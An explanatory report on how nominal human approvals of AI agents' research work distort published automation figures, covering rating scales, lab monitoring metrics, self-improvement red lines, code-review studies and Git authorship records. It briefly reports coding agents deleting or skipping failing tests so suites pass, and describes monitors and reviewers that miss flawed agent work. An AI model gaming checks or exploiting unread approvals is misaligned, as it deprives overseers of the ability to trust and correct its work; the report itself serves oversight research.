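# Nominal human review and the classification of AI research work as human

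## How AI research work is counted, and why a human approval can change the count

Nominal human review is an approval that a person records without examining the work closely enough to change the outcome. In most trades it raises questions of quality and blame, and in artificial intelligence (AI) it has also become a measurement problem. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now use those systems for much of the research that leads to the next ones, and in 2026 some of them began to publish figures for how much. The figures divide research work into classes, from work that humans do alone to work that AI does alone, based partly on whether a human supervised. So an approval can move a piece of work from "autonomous" to "supervised", or from "AI" to "human", even when the approver barely looked at it.

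*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research and development (R&D) as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to fill this gap, covering both the extent of automation and the ability of humans to oversee it as it speeds up. The scale that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted for its own figures in September 2026 combines these two separate subjects in one number.

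### The records that research leaves

Much AI research, along with the records of it, takes the form of software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running experiments and reading the results, without a human directing each step. A person usually picks the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

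A research team keeps its code in a shared store called a repository. To change the code, someone first makes a commit, which is a saved change with a date and an author's name attached. The name comes from the account or machine settings, so an agent working under an engineer's account can leave commits in the engineer's name. The next step is a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared version. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, comments on them or asks for corrections, and approves them when satisfied. Merging adds the commits to the shared code, and many teams configure the repository to block a merge until someone other than the author has approved the changes.

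An approval records who approved the work and when, but it doesn't show what the approver read unless they also wrote comments. This mattered less when a colleague's typing speed limited how much there was to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, and that human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

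Code is the easiest thing to count in such records, but the result depends heavily on which code is counted. The 80% in The Next Web's headline refers to production code, which runs Anthropic's systems. The Decoder, citing the same Anthropic publication, reported a figure above 90% that included scripts. Both figures measure who wrote the code, but not who decided that the experiment was worth running or who noticed that the result was wrong.

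### Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) starts from tasks instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modeled its approach on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to show which parts of AI research have been automated. So Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, in six categories that run from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the findings. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The table lists separately what each level requires of the AI and of the human.

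| Level | Name | The AI's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing | Does the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing a text | Does the work in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task noticeably | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
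| 4 | Leads | "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task "end to end" | "little or no human involvement" |

Epoch AI's rubric has no such columns. It gives each level one line and one number, so the number combines who produced the work with who supervised it. This does little harm from level 0 to level 3, because the AI's part grows visibly at each step. But levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in the human's part, which drops from supervision to almost nothing, while the AI's part grows only from most of the task to all of it.

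In a hypothetical case, an agent receives a one-line request to find out whether a different mix of training data improves a small model. It writes the code, runs forty experiments, picks a winner, drafts a summary and opens a pull request. At one company, the repository merges the change automatically once the software tests pass. At another, a researcher has to approve it, and does so eleven seconds after it arrives. At a third, the researcher reads the summary, notices that the agent compared its winner with a badly tuned baseline, and sends the work back for another run before approving it. A rater who checks only whether a human approved the change will put the first case at level 5 and the other two at level 4, even though the eleven-second approval had no more influence on the research than the automatic merge.

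On what seems the better reading of the scale, a rater who knew the approval was empty would choose level 5. Level 4 calls for a human who supervises and corrects the course as well as approving, while level 5 allows for "little" human involvement, which describes an eleven-second approval well. But supervision and course-correction often happen in someone's head or in a conversation, while the repository records approval by default. A rater who has only the record will tend to infer the supervision from the approval. The rubric's wording somewhat encourages this inference, because the human at level 2 "reviews everything", but the rubric does not mention reviewing everything at level 4, where there is far more AI work to read.

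Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and invites better methods. It designed them to record its own judgement of what current AI can do on a type of task. The rubric includes no test for establishing whether a particular person supervised a particular piece of work in a given week.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic adopted the scale to measure its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers the share of AI R&D that AI performs, the oversight of agents, and the division of computing power. The R&D Automation Index is the first of these measures.

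IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its research and development work. Anthropic sampled internal work records from July 2026, along with Slack messages and other documents, and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people at the company carried out the tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

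In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was rated level 4 on the index, where Claude leads, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher and none was at level 5, so more than 64% was at level 3 and less than 10% was at the levels where AI only helps or plays no part. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) also reports that the company intends to publish the measures regularly.

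The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain without a large change in what Claude can do, but reduced supervision could also have contributed. Level 3 requires close human direction and level 4 does not, so work moves up a level when a researcher stops directing it closely, even if the agent is no better. A recorded approval still keeps the work out of level 5, so a decline in human attention can increase the share that AI "leads" while leaving the "autonomous" share at zero.

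If one in ten of the approvals behind the 26% were empty, and a stricter judge moved the corresponding work to level 5, the share that Claude leads would fall to 23.4% and the autonomous share would rise from zero to 2.6%. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and finding the real rate would take evidence on review behaviour. But any rise from zero would change the headline, without Claude having done anything differently.

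The index does not measure review depth, meaning how much a reviewer examined and was able to change before approving. Neither do the oversight measures that Anthropic published alongside it. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary of the publication, lists these as coverage (the share of agent actions that pass through a monitor), the delay before review, and the rate of escalation. Coverage was 100% in August, but the monitor is an automated system that looks for dangerous actions. According to IT之家, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions that month. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human. These are sensible defences against an agent that deletes a database or leaks a password. An experiment with a bad baseline would pass all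 of them because it is not dangerous, and they were not designed to check whether the researcher who approved the experiment had read it.

The judge is a Claude model that rates work Claude did, using evidence Claude gathered. Park notes that outsiders would want a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or by another company's model. Such a check would be useful because it would expose a judge that is systematically generous or harsh. It would help less with empty approvals, because a second judge reading the same work records and Slack messages would find the same approval and still no record of what the approver checked. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could ask the approvers what they looked at, which a judge that only reads documents cannot do.

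### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days earlier, reports how often people stepped in while an agent was working. The company used an AI classifier to sort the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents, estimated how long each would take a human, and recorded whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. Over the latest six months, though, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant human steering, and need more of it as tasks become more complex.

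Interventions are better than approvals as evidence for classifying work, because they happen during the task and leave an instruction or correction that one can compare with what the agent did next. But a count of interventions gives a correction of the experimental method the same weight as a reminder to carry on. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and in research those may well be the ones where a human had most to contribute.

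If more than half of these successful tasks had an intervention, then fewer than half had none. In those, an agent did work that would take a skilled person four to eight hours, and nobody stepped in. Such a task might belong at level 4 or level 5, depending on how the result was reviewed. The work had a supervisor if a researcher studied the result and could have rejected it, but not if the researcher accepted it unread. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how closely results were reviewed, so it can't determine which level applies.

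The company's other figures measure volume. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than humans worked. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But running time is an input, and an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds a full day to the total. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research will probably not keep up with such metrics.

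OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of tasks, but to sort the text its agents produce rather than to rate automation levels. Only a minimal fraction of that text was high-level planning. The company says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. People could make all of these decisions while agents do nearly all of the work in between. Counting the work and counting the decisions could therefore give very different answers about how much of OpenAI's research is human, which is one reason to report production and review separately.

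### A red line that depends on approval

A wrong label makes a statistic misleading, but the consequences are more serious when a rule depends on the label. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West, and a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 produced a list of things that AI systems should never do. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The prohibition also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to an AI company's ordinary work of building a better model than its last one.

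The effect of this rule depends almost entirely on its last five words. "Explicit" means that someone must give the approval openly, so silence doesn't count, but it sets no standard for what that person must know or have read. If approval means a recorded act, a company whose agents design, train and test the next model complies as long as someone clicks a button at each stage, which need not delay the process by more than a few seconds. If approval means an informed decision that could have gone the other way, the same company may be breaking the rule even if every approval is on record.

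The statement requires human "assistance" as well as approval. Assistance seems the stronger safeguard because a human must contribute something, but the statement does not say what counts. If paying for the computing power or typing the original request is enough, no company could ever break the rule. If assistance means doing part of the research, it is already doubtful whether work at Epoch AI's level 4, where the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, complies when it produces a more capable model.

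Read literally, the red line concerns what a system should "be able to" do, which is a capacity rather than an event. If reviewers approve whatever reaches them, an AI system is in practice able to improve itself, even if every approval is on file. This reading seems closest to what worried the signatories. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector would have to find out what the reviewers would have done with bad work and could not learn that from the approval records.

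Later proposals face the same difficulty. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) "without human oversight". He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model compresses text. Kaplan sees drawbacks in this. Loss does have one advantage here, though. Human approval cannot change it, because it is a property of the model regardless of who did the research. Under a limit on research automation, a human's approval could change how much of the work counts as automated.

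### Who gains from a high figure and who from a low one

A company that sells AI benefits from reporting that AI does much of its research. Customers may reasonably infer that a system good enough for a leading laboratory is good enough for them, and investors may expect faster progress. Public targets add to this incentive. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and the publication with the intervention figures declares the goal met. A company that wants a high figure may be tempted to wrongly credit AI with work that humans steered closely.

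When a measure of automated research triggers an obligation, companies have a reason to keep the figure low instead. A cap on automated research, a threshold in a company's own safety policy, or a ban along the lines of the IDAIS statement would each create this incentive. Adding human approvals is an easier way to lower the figure than slowing the research down, and it requires no false statement, because the approvals did take place.

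Such thresholds already exist, and judgements about them can be close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence behind such judgements can also be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the company's February report, notes that Anthropic based its assessment of Opus 4.6 primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. With so little evidence, a change in how people describe their own supervision could alter the result.

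The same company can have reasons to report both high and low figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, points out that the index appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown of the industry. A high figure supports that call by making the matter look urgent, and it also advertises Claude. OpenAI was in a similar position. It published its acceleration figures while Pachocki, as Kahn reports, was asking for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If those rules are adopted, both companies will have reason to prefer lower numbers than the ones they have published. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on pace, presumably because the work itself would change. The numbers would also shift if the company changed only how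 it labelled the work, and the two changes would look alike from outside.

There is no known public case of an AI developer deliberately reclassifying work to move such a figure, and this section argues only that the motive and opportunity exist. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, however, because the records that would reveal one are private and even invited inspectors cannot publish much of what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to a large body of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were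 uncertain how to put it together.

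## Recognising approval without review

People can start approving work without reviewing it even when nobody means to deceive. A researcher may read every line an agent writes in January and approve most of its work unread by June, without deciding to stop reading. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from software development, where approvals leave records that outsiders can study.

### How reviewers stop reading

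Approval without review usually begins with a rise in the volume of work to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the median regular contributor to the open-source AI projects it studied submitted 183% more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), practitioners describe spending more hours on review than before, but one estimates that writing code has become 10 to 25 times faster, with no comparable growth in review capacity. Generated code also takes more effort to read, because the reviewer has to work out what it is for instead of checking it against a colleague's stated intention.

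Some people at the leading laboratories have already largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first produced. He added that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

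A reviewer with too much to read has to choose what to read closely, and will be tempted to skim code that looks clean. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for new functions that repeat what the project already contains, a fault that clean code can hide. They compared each new function in a pull request with every existing function, scored how similar they were in meaning, and kept the highest score. The average was 1.87 times as high for agents (0.287) as for humans (0.153). Yet reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust than their comments on human ones. The researchers infer that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant.

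That inference goes further than the data. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in a single project, while the comments come from a wider set of 3,858. A program trained on general English rated the comments' tone, and a reviewer can read closely and still be polite. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites the study as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, which the study didn't measure. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises better evidence on appearance, from an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers. Telling developers that AI had written a revision had no clear effect on whether they accepted it, but making the code more complex led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

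Passing tests give a busy reviewer another reason to move on. GitHub warns that some agents delete or skip failing tests so that the test suite passes, and that the more dangerous mistakes are in code that passes every test but is still wrong. The problem is worse in research because software tests check whether an experiment ran but provide little evidence that it was fair, so an experiment with a badly tuned baseline can pass them all.

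Most of the time, though, the unread work is fine, so the reviewer who skims it suffers no consequences. The closest evidence on this step concerns permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Neither figure proves carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

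Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

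This decline would be expected if a long run of harmless requests teaches people to approve without checking, but tiredness would produce the same pattern. The experiment did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the classifier. Still, 86% is a very high miss rate for commands the company describes as clearly dangerous. Users of the real product reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, against 3% of individual permission requests, so people may well look harder when decisions are larger and less frequent.

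Refusing also takes more effort than approving. A reviewer can approve with a click, but refusing means explaining why, waiting, and reading the work again, often while colleagues are held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. With agents, the reviewer's effort may also be wasted. GitHub warns that activity on a pull request can stop after a thorough review, or that the agent may misunderstand the comments and keep making changes without progress.

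Approval without review predates AI. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that senior developers in industry sometimes accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". Agents have greatly increased the amount of work sent to people who already had this habit.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Experimenters often measure it by asking people for a judgement, showing them a machine's advice, and counting how often they abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

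Measured this way, the effect is modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to reverse a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in another 29. Time pressure made the errors from these reversals larger but no more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The automation bias rate was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and people in both samples rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

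These rates probably understate the problem in code review. The participants had their own opinion to defend before they saw the machine's answer. Someone who opens a finished pull request usually has no independent answer to compare it with. The West Point experiment also covered only cases where people followed bad advice, not cases where they overlooked a fault that the machine's output left out. A researcher who misses a bad baseline in an agent's report makes the second kind of mistake.

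Other evidence suggests that some laboratory results exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the bias was much weaker in studies that detected it under similar conditions. Anthropic's paid testers resemble the online workers in this respect. A researcher whose own experiment depends on the code has better reason to read it, but that reason weakens when the code belongs to someone else's project and the reviewer is named only because the rules require a second person.

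A machine can also steer reviewers' attention without convincing them of anything false. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automatically written review kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the places it pointed to. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, adds that these reviewers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. This matters for classification because the many comments such a review leaves on the record show that a person was active, even though the machine may have chosen what that person examined.

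Knowing that AI wrote the code does not seem to make reviewers careless. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 participants as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-generated, and found that they examined the labelled code just as closely and spent longer on it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, of whom 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of AI-authored work, compared with 19.4% for human work. Respondents were reporting what they believe they do, presumably with an ordinary pull request in mind rather than the thirtieth of the day. Even so, the two studies together make it hard to blame empty approvals on a naive faith in AI, and workload, habit and the difficulty of objecting explain them better.

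### Review in open-source AI projects

The GitHub analysis by Bodkin and colleagues is the largest study of how human review has changed in AI development. It covers 224 organisations and 2,135 repositories, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter studied. It compares the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with a baseline from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in general use. A pull request counts as reviewed if at least one human other than its author gave it a formal review within eight weeks.

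The analysis separates pull requests where the researchers could trace AI use from those where they could not. A third group contains pull requests from "fleet operators", 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone and make no claim about whether AI wrote their code. The table compares combined figures for the three months of early 2024 with figures for June 2026. It counts only comments that humans attached to particular lines, and the comment rate covers only pull requests that a human reviewed.

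| Group | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Reviewed, June 2026, weighted by contributors | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 78% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | 78% | none found | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 49% | 20% | 44% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

In a simple count, AI pull requests are reviewed less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points over the nine months. This count gives most weight to the repositories that merge the most pull requests. When the researchers weighted each repository by its number of core contributors instead, the gap disappeared. The typical contributor therefore works in a project that reviews AI work about as often as other work, and the shortfall comes from projects that merge a great many AI pull requests relative to their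 number of core contributors. This is consistent with the argument about volume, but it does not support a general claim that humans approve AI code without reviewing it.

The fleet accounts deserve more attention than the gap between AI and non-AI work. For the other two groups combined, the share of merged pull requests with a human review was 77% in both early 2024 and June 2026. With the fleet accounts included, it fell from 76% to 68%. Their review rate dropped while their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The drop is much smaller among repositories that were active throughout, so newly active repositories account for a good part of it. In the repositories active throughout, the fleet review rate had a quarterly median of 40%.

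Comments per thousand lines fell in every group, to 46% of the early 2024 level where the researchers detected no AI and to 36% where they did. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention. In their monthly totals, the average reviewed pull request outside the fleet accounts had about 370 changed lines in early 2024 and received 1.45 comments. By June 2026 it had about 600 lines if no AI was detected and 770 if it was, and received 1.1 comments either way. Reviewers therefore wrote roughly a quarter fewer comments per pull request, and larger pull requests account for most of the remaining decline in comments per thousand lines. The line counts also include generated files and copies of other people's code, which reviewers would have no reason to comment on.

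The comparison between AI and other work is also blurred because detection methods find only part of the AI use. Some tools leave no trace by default, and a common way of merging erases the traces that others leave. The 17% of pull requests with traceable AI use in the second quarter of 2026 is therefore a minimum, and the group without detected AI certainly contains some AI work. This may be one reason comment rates in the two groups have converged.

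### How people review agents' pull requests

Several other studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from five coding agents, and their findings appear to conflict. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people produced with an agent received no comment or review from anyone except their author and AI bots, compared with 19.8% for purely human pull requests in the same repositories. Newcomers who used agents got the least scrutiny. Of their merged pull requests, 87% had no outside human response, and the average one merged in about four hours, versus 3.7 days for newcomers working without agents.

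Pull requests that agents submitted from their own bot accounts showed the opposite pattern, with fewer than 2% of the merged ones lacking a human response. Part of the contrast comes from how the study counts responses. When an agent opens a pull request from a bot account, a comment by the person who requested the work counts as an outside response. If the same person opens it from their own account, their comments count as the author's and are excluded. A human name on the work may also reduce scrutiny.

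Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) report in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the same account had submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, against 57.6% of human ones. Some of the people who merged their own agent pull requests will have read the agent's work carefully first, and others will have merged it unread, but neither group leaves an outside review. Another explanation, which Gao and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that people may mostly give agents easy tasks that need little discussion.

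*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, 61.4% had no recorded review and only 15.9% showed any human participation. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, humans took part in the two kinds at almost the same rate, 30.1% for agent pull requests and 30.8% for human ones. The study counts a silent approval as no review, which probably helps to explain why the 30.8% figure for human work is so much lower than the one in *On Autopilot?*.

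The content of the comments did differ. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A person may write such an instruction after reading carefully or after glancing at a failed test. Even the remaining comments, which the study classes as human review, include bare acknowledgements such as "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

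Research on silent approvals, meaning approvals without comments, predates agents. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined five large software projects and found that 64.7% of pull requests had reviews without comments. A manual check found superficial review 3.5 times as often in these as in reviews with comments. If one in ten reviews with comments were superficial, about one in three silent ones would be, so most silent approvals would still be genuine. Silent approvals also had more commits added afterwards, but the related issues were no more likely to be reopened, so the study offers little evidence that silent approval let worse code through.

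### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that an automatic merging rule can leave the same entry in a project's history as a careful reader, so an assessor has to look at what surrounds the entry. Each sign in the table is a reason to ask a question, but each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Reason for doubt | Innocent explanation |
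|---|---|---|
| The approval has no comments | No record of what the approver read | The approver discussed the work elsewhere, or found nothing to correct |
| One person submitted and merged the work | No second reader | That person directed the agent and read the result before submitting it |
| New commits follow the approval | The approver may never have seen the final version | The commits fix a typo or make a change the approver asked for |
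| The reviewer almost never refuses | Approval may have become a reflex | The reviewer stops bad work earlier, at the plan or during the run |
| The only human comments are orders to the agent | The person may be reacting to error messages | Close reading led to the orders |
| Comments appear only where an AI reviewer commented first | The machine may have directed the whole review | The AI reviewer found the real problems |
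| The approved change removes or skips tests | A careful reader would have asked why | The tests covered a feature that the change deletes |
| One account merges hundreds of pull requests a quarter | Few people could read that much | The changes are routine version updates |

Silent approval is the easiest of these to misjudge. Two researchers may spend an hour at a whiteboard arguing about an agent's experiment, then have it rerun with a better baseline. One of them approves the final version within seconds and without comment, because she already knows what is in it. The record looks the same as for the eleven-second approval that had no influence on the research. Her chat messages, the earlier run and the reason for repeating it would show the difference, so an assessor should ask for them before judging the approval nominal.

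A low refusal rate can mislead in the same way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. Someone who counted only their approvals would take them for the least attentive users. It helps to compare a person's approvals with their interruptions and rejected plans.

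Late commits and disabled tests deserve the most weight, because an assessor can open them and see what the reviewer let through. A missing comment deserves much less. *"LGTM" isn't automatically a bad code review comment* (2024), a post by a software developer, argues that reviewers should not write needless remarks to prove that they looked. Also, if a company learns that assessors treat silence as a lack of review, its staff can add a sentence to every approval, or have an agent write one, and the comments will then be no better evidence of review than the approvals themselves.

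## Tracing who wrote work committed under a human name

Whether an approval was empty matters most when an agent did the work, but repositories often name a person as the author of that work. A human-authored commit wrapper is a commit that carries a human's name although an agent produced its content. An assessor who relies on the name will class the work as human and may never ask how closely anyone reviewed it. Most wrappers probably come from default settings and tidy habits, and careful researchers leave them too.

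### What Git records

Git is the version-control system behind GitHub and most other code repositories. Every Git commit records an author, who is credited with writing the change, and a committer, who put it into the repository in its present form, with a separate date for each. When engineers commit their own work, both fields hold the same name, and Git doesn't check that it is true. The commit message can end with extra lines that name other people or tools, but these are ordinary text that anyone editing the message can add or delete.

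| Entry | Usual meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author | This person wrote the change | Whether an agent wrote it using the person's settings |
| Committer | This person or service added the commit in its current form | Whether they read it |
| Dates | When the author first saved the change, and when the committer last recreated it | How long the work took |
| Co-authored-by | Another person or an agent helped to write the change | How much each wrote |
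| Signed-off-by | This person had the right to submit the change | Who wrote it, and whether anyone checked it |
| Reviewed-by | This person reviewed the change | How closely |

One small change can involve several of these roles. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated an eight-line change to the documentation of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Christian Brauner had written it three weeks earlier, so he is the author. Corbet, who applied it to a branch and simplified the explanation, is the committer. Both signed off, and three other people had added Reviewed-by lines. The record therefore names five people, one of whom wrote the change. Another developer then replied with a Reviewed-by line and the comment "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

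### How an agent's work gets a human author

The simplest way for AI work to end up under a human name is for an agent to commit code through an engineer's account, which puts the engineer's name in both the author and committer fields. The Next Web mentions an Anthropic engineer who had not written a line of code in five months because Claude was writing it. If the commits from those months carry the engineer's name, a count of commits by author would classify Claude's work as human programming. Cryptographic signatures on the commits would not show who wrote the code, because they prove only that someone or something with access to the engineer's key signed them.

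Squashing, which combines several commits into one, can also hide an agent's contribution. Suppose an agent makes nine commits, each with a co-author line, and an engineer adds a tenth that corrects a file name. After the squash, the shared history may contain a single commit by the engineer with no mention of the agent. Teams squash commits to make the history shorter and easier to search. The original ten often remain on the pull request's page, so an assessor should look there before relying on the shared history.

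Attribution lines are also unreliable. Some tools add a line naming themselves and others don't, and teams can switch the lines off, perhaps for reasons unrelated to concealment. Brauner's change removed model names from the kernel's disclosure tag because he thought they gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Corbet noted that at least one maintainer, a developer who decides which changes to accept, was deleting the tags before applying patches (proposed changes sent by email). A contributor who disclosed AI use could therefore still end up as the only named author of an unmarked commit.

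The account an agent uses affects approvals in the same way as comments. If the agent opens a pull request from a bot account, the person who requested the work can also approve it, unless the repository forbids this. If the agent works in that person's account, a rule against approving one's own changes requires someone else to approve. A pull request with one approval may therefore have involved two people if it came from a person's account, but only one if it came from a bot's. An assessor needs to know who started the agent before counting reviewers.

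### What "Signed-off-by" certifies

The sign-off is the easiest of these entries to mistake for a claim of authorship. It refers to a short text that the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces in full. Kernel developers adopted it after SCO Group alleged, in litigation in the early 2000s, that Linux included its code without permission. They wanted a documented chain of who had submitted each change, and a statement from each person that they had the right to submit it.

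Someone who signs off certifies that at least one of three clauses applies:

- (a) They created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence.
- (b) It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a licence that allows them to submit it.
- (c) Another person who had certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

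Clause (d) adds that the signer accepts a permanent public record of the contribution. Signers don't have to specify which of the first three clauses they rely on, so a sign-off doesn't show whether the signer wrote the change or passed it on. The kernel's explanation, *Sign your work*, describes the line as certifying that "you wrote it or otherwise have the right to pass it on". The certificate does not mention reading or testing the contribution. Git can add the line automatically, and the software that many projects use to enforce the rule checks that the line is present and correctly formatted.

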